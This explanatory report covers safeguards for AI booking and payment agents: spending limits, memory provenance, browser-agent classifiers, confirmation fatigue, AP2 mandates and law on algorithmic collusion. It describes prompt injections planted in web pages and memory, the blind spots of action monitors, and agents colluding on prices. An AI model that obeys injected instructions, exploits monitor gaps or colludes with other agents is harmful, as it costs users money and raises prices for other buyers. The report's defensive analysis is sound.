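Suppose a user asks the booking agent for the cheapest quiet room in New York for two nights. The user sets a $600 spending limit, approves three booking sites and requires a final confirmation. One page contains a hidden instruction to pay a $40 "licence fee" to an unknown site. Training or a filter may stop the agent from following it, and a plan written in advance would have no step for such a payment. If these defences fail, the spending limit, the list of approved sites and the final confirmation still apply.

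| What the agent tries to buy | Spending limit | Approved seller | Confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A $40 "licence fee" from an unknown site | Allows it | Blocks it | Not reached |
| An $1,100 suite on an approved site | Blocks it | Allows it | Not reached |
| A $450 room for the wrong weekend | Allows it | Allows it | The user may notice the dates |
| A $580 room when a similar one costs $390 | Allows it | Allows it | Nothing looks wrong |

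The limits don't block the last purchase because they only rule out forbidden purchases and don't rank permitted ones, and both rooms are permitted. The agent may have chosen the more expensive room because of a countdown timer, a false rating or gradual drift towards comfort. The confirmation screen shows the right city, the right dates and a price within the budget, but not the $390 room that the agent didn't choose.

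Shi and colleagues state that Progent cannot prevent this kind of failure. A tighter limit would help only if the user already knew that $390 was enough, which would mean doing much of the search the agent was meant to do. A screen that also showed the cheapest suitable alternative would give the user a comparison, provided the agent had correctly judged which rooms were suitable.

The limits still reduce the damage. Here the user loses $190, and could lose at most $600 if the limit covers the whole task. If it applied to each payment separately, ten payments of $580 would all pass. Approving a seller also gives little protection on a marketplace where thousands of businesses share one site.

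### Source records for memory

The agent might also choose the $580 room because a note from an earlier session says the user prefers that hotel. Recording the note's source would make the note easier to judge. "Prefers the Grand Hotel" looks like the user's own preference, but if the note adds "from the Grand Hotel's website, 3 March", the user has a reason to delete it.

CaMeL's tags do the same job within a single task, and a memory system would have to keep them between sessions. When the agent summarises several sources, it should trust the summary no more than the least reliable of them. Otherwise, a hotel's claim could become a trusted fact because the agent rewrote it. Secure-CUA avoids part of the problem by keeping untrusted text out of its history and covering it again when it reappears on a later page.

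As Motwani's tests showed, such labels protect best when software enforces them. But a label can still name the wrong source. If a company planted text through one of the "summarise with AI" buttons that Microsoft found, the label would name the user as the source. A user who reviewed the list of memories might notice a recommendation they never made. But few people are likely to read hundreds of entries regularly, and those who do may miss a plausible false one. It would be more practical to show the user the relevant entries and their sources when the agent is about to spend money.

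### Safeguards in commercial browsers

The major developers now combine several of these layers. Google Chrome has a separate model, the User Alignment Critic, which compares each proposed action with the user's goal and can veto it. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) explains that the critic sees only a description of the action and no unfiltered web content, so a hostile page can't influence it directly. The critic therefore has less information, and an overpriced room would probably look like a normal part of a hotel search.

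Chrome also limits which sites the agent can use for each task. The full design has one list of sites the agent may read and another of sites where it may also click and type. Google began with a simpler version that has only the second list. This may explain why, a few weeks later, Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that Gemini in Chrome could still read content embedded from another site. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) lists the critic and the site limits among Chrome's main protections as of August, along with a visible log of the agent's work and human approval before financial transactions.

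Anthropic's browser agent screens web content for likely injections and warns the model about them. A second classifier compares each action with the user's request before the action runs. Unlike Chrome's critic, this classifier receives the latest screenshot, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely*. The screenshot gives it more context but could also expose it to an attacker's text. Claude asks for permission before it opens financial sites, and Anthropic advises against using it to manage financial accounts. The user remains responsible for anything Claude buys.

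The attack success rates Anthropic reports depend heavily on the test. It retired its original browser test after Claude Opus 5 and two other models resisted every attack, even without extra safeguards. On a harder test with attacks from professional testers, 3.8% of the attacks that reached Opus 5 succeeded without safeguards. With both classifiers, none succeeded against Opus 5 and 0.3% succeeded against Claude Fable 5.

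Claude Opus 4.5 let through 1.4% of attacks on the original test. On the harder one, it let through 16.7%, even with the strongest safeguards of November 2025. Anthropic also changed the grading and the model's reasoning settings, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but the gap is large.

OpenAI assumes that some attacks will succeed and tries to limit the harm. An attacker needs both a way to influence the agent and an action that can do damage, such as sending data to an outsider. A safeguard called Safe Url checks whether the agent is about to send information from the conversation to a third party. If so, it shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer. OpenAI also has its agents ask for confirmation before important actions such as purchases, and recommends logged-out mode for tasks that don't need an account.

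None of these documents claims complete protection. In an August 2026 demonstration, Zenity hijacked the browser agents of all three companies, which suggests that this caution is justified.

### Confirmation fatigue

Confirmations help only if people read them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so this rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore ran a controlled study in which 1,053 paid developers each faced a dangerous command without knowing what the study was testing.

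People stopped only 143 of the dangerous commands, or 13.6%, while an automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. According to Hyrax, people caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. If people and the classifier erred independently, using both would let through about 9.5% of dangerous commands (0.11 × 0.864), compared with 11% for the classifier alone.

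Anthropic had an interest in the outcome because it used these results to justify making automatic approval the default. The study also tested accidental damage by a coding agent. Willison accepts that automatic checks are better than constant requests for approval, but worries more about prompt injection, where an attacker can look for the 11% that the classifier misses.

The figures probably overstate how often people would miss a bad purchase, because payment requests are rarer than coding commands and include a price. Hyrax notes that the same users who approve nearly every command reject 39% of the agent's plans, which suggests that they are more careful when decisions are fewer and larger. The Frontier Model Forum warns that frequent requests can create an "illusion of oversight". Users are more likely to consider a request carefully if the agent asks once, just before paying, than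 if it has already asked about every page it opened.

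## Identity, payment and market rules for many agents

Safeguards that check each purchase or account separately can miss coordinated market manipulation. Suppose one company owns fifty accounts and uses their booking agents to push up an airfare. Each agent stays within its spending limit, buys from an approved airline and gets confirmation before paying. Every safeguard works as designed, but other travellers still pay more. A check on any one account would find nothing wrong, because detecting the scheme requires seeing how the accounts are connected.

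Deng and colleagues argue that, besides secure agents, a network of agents needs services that can verify one another's identities and permissions and trace where tasks and data came from. It also needs a way to isolate an agent or revoke its access after an attack.

### Identifying who is behind an agent

Visa announced its Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025. Each approved agent signs its requests with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the agent's public key. Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* explains that a valid signature shows which agent sent the request and that nobody has altered it. Shops check the signature against Visa's registry of approved agents, according to VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*. They can also leave the checking to an infrastructure company, as Cloudflare's *Securing agentic commerce*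 describes.

This separates approved agents from unknown bots, but it doesn't distinguish fifty travellers from one company with fifty accounts, since all of them could use the same approved agent. Visa's broader idea, "know your agent", comes closer to making that distinction. PYMNTS's *Visa Maps a Path to Agentic Commerce That Feels Familiar* reports that it links an authenticated person or business to the agent, the payment credential and the limits of the agent's authority.

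If ratings were tied to verified owners, the operator in the used-car experiment could not have escaped a bad reputation by replacing its sellers. It could have paid other people to register sellers on its behalf, but that would have added expense and created witnesses. Identity checks protect less against hijacking, because an honest owner's agent can follow an injected instruction and still produce a valid signature.

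Directories could apply similar checks to the services that agents look for, and other safeguards depend on those checks. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of the payment protocol AP2, assumes that registry records and agent cards are authentic. If the fake "FastBooking" service entered a directory under its own key, its signatures would verify. A correct listing shows only who runs a service, so the hotel that invented a VIP status would also pass the checks. The directory's operator therefore needs a way to remove dishonest services, and agents need to check for removals before they reuse a saved address.

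### One purchase under AP2

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google introduced in September 2025, is an open standard for signed records, called mandates, of what a user has authorised an agent to buy. A checkout mandate covers the goods and a payment mandate covers the payment. An open mandate sets limits for a purchase the agent has yet to find, while a closed one covers a specific order. In version 0.2, Google added support for purchases made without the user present.

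AP2's *Flow Examples* give the steps for a purchase in which a user wants either of two rooms at a New York hotel, for at most $600, as soon as one becomes available.

1. The agent drafts an open checkout mandate that names the hotel and the two rooms, and an open payment mandate with the $600 limit.
2. A "trusted surface", a screen that runs on ordinary code without a language model, shows the user both mandates. The user approves them, for example with a fingerprint, and the surface signs them. They contain the agent's public key, so no other agent can use them.
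3. The user leaves. When a room becomes available, the hotel sends the agent a signed order with the price.
4. The agent signs closed versions of both mandates. Each includes a hash of the order, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the order.
5. The credential provider, which supplies the user's payment details, checks the payment mandates against the user's limits and issues a payment token.
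6. The hotel checks the checkout mandates against its order and the user's limits, then starts the payment. Its payment processor confirms that the payment belongs to that order.
7. The hotel and the processor return signed receipts.

AP2 doesn't move money. The card issuer approves the charge, and the hotel then receives its money through the usual card system. A draft on the website of the IETF, which develops internet standards, also leaves moving the money to the payment processor or the service that holds it.

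### What the signatures prove

| Signature | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| On the open mandates | The holder of the user's key approved these limits | Whether the user understood them |
| On the hotel's order | The hotel offered this room at this price | Whether the room is quiet or its reviews are real |
| On the closed mandates | The authorised agent accepted this order | Why the agent chose it |
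| On the payment receipt | The processor accepted or rejected the payment | Whether the hotel will honour the booking |

As an exception to the first row, AP2 also lets a trusted agent provider sign with its own key. That signature shows only that the provider vouches for the user's consent. *Beyond the Mandate* adds that the agent's signature represents the user's authorisation only if it matches the key in a valid open mandate and the purchase meets that mandate's limits.

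AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that preventing prompt injection is infeasible and treats every agent as a potential attacker. The limits cap the loss, but a hijacked agent may still choose badly. A booking for the overpriced $580 room from the earlier example would still have four valid signatures.

The available limits also fit some requests poorly. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* defines two limits on the goods, a list of approved merchants and a list of acceptable items identified by product ID. A request for "the cheapest quiet room in New York" fits neither, so someone would have to turn it into a list of particular rooms or define a new kind of limit, which the protocol allows.

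An agent can also overspend by using one open mandate for several orders at once. AP2 requires the agent to wait for a rejection before it tries again, but AP2 also expects attackers to control the agent. Payment companies may refuse overlapping mandates but don't have to. If three approved shops each accepted a $600 order before anyone noticed the overlap, the user could owe $1,800. *Beyond the Mandate* is stricter and requires verifiers to enforce the limit on the running total.

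OpenAI's system for purchases in ChatGPT makes each authorisation single-use (OpenAI, *Delegated Payment Spec*). OpenAI sets a maximum charge and an expiry time based on what the user has selected (OpenAI, *Key concepts*). This suits a purchase the user has already chosen better than one the agent still has to find. Cryptocurrency payments raise a further problem, which *Signed but Unbound* (2026) calls an "authority gap" between mandates and wallet signatures.

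In a dispute, the mandates and receipts show what the user and each company saw. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* does not specify how long companies must keep these records or how investigators would retrieve them. It also excludes delegation from one shopping agent to another, so the records may be incomplete when a booking agent hands its hotel search to another agent. AP2 provides evidence about who was at fault, but payment networks still have to decide who bears the loss.

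The FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry body best known for login standards, announced in April that it would build on AP2 and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent. Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, explains that AP2 defines what the user consented to, while Verifiable Intent lets banks and shops check the proof independently. The alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* describes the payment specifications as still in development.

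### Linking records across accounts

Even if fifty purchases each had a valid set of mandates, an investigator would need to connect accounts, messages, orders and movements of money to show that the purchases belonged to one scheme. Li and colleagues had much of this information for the ten agents in their simulated cryptocurrency exchange, but they could not trace each step because their records had no ID linking a request to the balance change it caused and no proof that messages had arrived. Two of the researchers screened all 576 rounds by hand for relevant records. They agreed on 563, and a third researcher settled the rest. Screening by hand would not be manageable in a market with millions of agents.

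They suggest that a wallet should record blocked requests and consider them when the agent tries again with another asset or trading partner. Under this rule, the wallet would have checked the whale's fifth attempt to sell its tokens more closely because the previous four were blocked.

Financial firms already keep audit trails of orders, but Ren and colleagues point out that when an agent places an order, the trail shows what it ordered but no longer shows why. An agent's explanation can be wrong, its memory can change between orders, and a vendor can update the model without the firm's involvement. They list ten kinds of record that a reviewer would want, including time-stamped inputs, the model version and any human approval. None of the studies they reviewed recorded everything needed to reconstruct a single decision.

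Failures would still be hard to diagnose with better records. Ren and colleagues cite a benchmark of failed runs by teams of agents. The best method identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases but the decisive step in only 14.2%. They rank outside evidence, such as a broker's statement, above anything the agent reports about itself.

### Order limits and market surveillance

Limits on rapid or bulk orders work even if nobody understands the agents. For example, an airline could allow each customer four unpaid reservations and release the seats after an hour. But one owner with fifty accounts could still hold 200 seats, so the limit depends on how well the airline can identify accounts that share an owner.

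In the US, the Better Online Ticket Sales Act of 2016 already bans people from getting around a seller's purchase limits for event tickets. In August 2025 the Federal Trade Commission sued the ticket broker Key Investment Group, alleging that it had used thousands of Ticketmaster accounts to get around such limits.

Speed limits are harder to design because honest buyers also use fast agents. Google's example for AP2's new mode is an agent that buys limited-run tickets the moment they go on sale. If ten thousand fans used such an agent, their orders might arrive in the same second and look like an attack. A lottery among all orders from the first ten minutes would remove the advantage of speed without requiring the seller to judge buyers' motives.

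An exchange can compare every order on its system, which no single wallet can do. It can also halt trading, which stopped the fake-headline crash in Wang and Saxena's simulation. Surveillance is harder in ordinary commerce because each shop sees only its own customers and a plan to manipulate prices may exist only in private messages.

Shared records could do harm if competitors can read them, because collusion is easier to sustain when sellers notice each other's price cuts. Detailed logs should therefore be available to a supervisor but not to other sellers.

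### Agreement and intent

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. Two hotels whose agents separately learn to keep rates high may not have formed any of these. Tran and Yu note that competition law targets agreements between people and so may not cover tacit collusion. The emails in Vending-Bench Arena look much more like an agreement, but a court would still have to decide whether a promise between two programs counts as a promise between their owners.

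Manipulation law has a similar difficulty with intent. The US ban on spoofing covers traders who place an order intending to cancel it before it executes, but an investigator examining Byrd's trading program would find only an instruction to increase the value of a portfolio. The EU's Market Abuse Regulation also covers trades and orders that are likely to give misleading signals, whatever the trader intended, with an exception for legitimate trading reasons.

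### Harrington's proposal

The economist Joseph Harrington addressed the first problem in his 2018 article *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*. Courts look for communication between people because they can't observe a manager's strategy directly, but a pricing program's strategy can be tested. Harrington proposed banning programs with certain properties, such as rewarding a competitor for keeping prices high and punishing it for cutting them. An authority would feed a program test data and watch how it responds. Researchers would first have to establish, in simulated markets, which properties tend to accompany high prices and rarely occur under competition.

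Tran and Yu's forced price cuts are a working version of such a test, and their results show two problems a ban would face. Even short-sighted sellers partly follow a price cut, so the authority would have to decide how strong a response counts as punishment. Language models also give less repeatable answers than older pricing programs. When Tran and Yu ran identical copies of a market without forcing a price cut, the copies gave the same answer in 94% to 98% of calls on models the researchers hosted themselves, but in only 23% to 45% through OpenAI's service. This variation adds noise rather than bias, and more runs would reduce it, but a firm that faced a fine based on a few runs would have good grounds to object.

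A more basic objection is that the ban would miss some high prices. Tran and Yu trained two sets of agents, and customers paid the same under both. Harrington's rule could cover the set that matched price cuts but would not cover the other.

### The audit by Hartline and colleagues

Jason Hartline, Sheng Long and Chenhao Zhang took a different approach in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024). Their audit uses the data that a pricing algorithm collects, and asks how much profit the seller passed up. Let *p<sub>t</sub>* be the price in period *t* and π<sub>*t*</sub>(*p*) the profit the seller would have made at price *p*, given its competitors' prices at the time. Over *T* periods, the seller's calibrated regret is

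max<sub>σ</sub> (1/*T*) Σ<sub>*t*</sub> [π<sub>*t*</sub>(σ(*p<sub>t</sub>*)) − π<sub>*t*</sub>(*p<sub>t</sub>*)],

where σ is any rule that replaces each price the seller charged with another. A seller that responds well to market conditions has a regret close to zero. The colluding hotel earned 10 a week when it could have earned 14 that week by undercutting, so its regret is 4. The auditor doesn't have to find an agreement or a punishment. Both sets of Tran and Yu's agents should fail, because a price cut would have raised profit in the period when it happened.

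The audit requires a lot of data. To estimate what would have sold at other prices, the seller has to try some of them and keep the results. Profit also depends on costs, which the auditor may not know. If the hotel could convince the auditor that a room costing it $60 a night actually cost $120, a high rate would look more like an honest response to the market.

An agent that prices badly without any coordination would also fail the audit, as the clumsy traders in Struski and colleagues' experiment might. This is a serious objection to fining every seller that fails, but a weaker one to ordering the seller to fix its software. For an authority that mainly wants lower prices, the audit seems more useful than Harrington's ban, provided a failed audit leads first to a correction rather than a finding of guilt.

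### New laws and supervisors' positions

Recent US state laws mostly keep the idea of an agreement but extend it. California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 2026, bans using a shared pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade. A shared algorithm is one that two or more parties use and that draws on competitors' data. The law also bans coercing others into adopting the algorithm's prices. A plaintiff's initial complaint no longer has to include facts that tend to rule out independent action. Two hotels that buy the same pricing agent could fall under this law, but two with separately developed agents probably would not.

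New York went further for housing, and since December 2025 has barred landlords from setting rents with software that coordinates prices among them. The ban covers landlords who use such software knowingly or with reckless disregard. A separate New York law requires businesses to tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price. This disclosure may help a customer who would otherwise pay more than a neighbour, but it doesn't prevent two sellers from both charging too much.

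Financial supervisors have focused on the firm that uses the agent. Ren and colleagues report that EU rules require investment firms to test trading algorithms before deployment, apply controls before each trade, monitor activity in real time and keep records. The European Securities and Markets Authority holds firms fully responsible for algorithms they get from outside suppliers, and extends its expectations on governance and explainability to AI. In the US, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, replaced their guidance on model risk in April 2026. The new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, which it describes as novel and rapidly evolving. The EU sets clearer duties for each firm, but neither approach establishes who is responsible when agents from many firms cause a crash together.

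### Privacy, small operators and escape routes

Records that expose a Sybil scheme also reveal where ordinary people travel and what they buy. AP2 limits this by splitting the record between the shop, which receives the checkout mandate, and the payment companies, which receive the payment mandate with only the limits relevant to that purchase. A shared hash lets an investigator join the two in a dispute. This protects privacy well when the complaint is about a particular purchase, but it is less helpful for surveillance, which has to connect purchases before anyone knows that something is wrong. A compromise would give each owner a pseudonym that a supervisor can trace to a real name only with good cause. The airline could then count reservations per owner without knowing who the travellers' other agents buy from.

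Common rules could help or hurt small businesses. AP2's documents argue that a patchwork of private systems would cost small businesses most, because they would have to support each one. But common rules can also favour large companies. To connect directly to OpenAI's payment system, a business must be a payment company or a merchant that stores card data at the top compliance level of the card industry's security standard. Everyone else goes through a provider such as Stripe. The Agentic Commerce Protocol, the standard behind ChatGPT's checkout, lets shops decline particular agents and each AI platform decide which businesses may take part. A small developer that can't get its agent onto an approved list may lose access to customers even if it has done nothing wrong.

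Strict rules can also push dishonest operators elsewhere. An operator that fails Visa's checks could list its agents on an open blockchain registry, where posting a false rating costs a few cents. It would find fewer customers there as long as most shops and users stay with the card networks. Identity rules are likely to work best where leaving is expensive, as it is for an airline that depends on card payments. They are likely to work worst in cryptocurrency markets, where much of the manipulation already takes place and a trader can open a new wallet for almost nothing.
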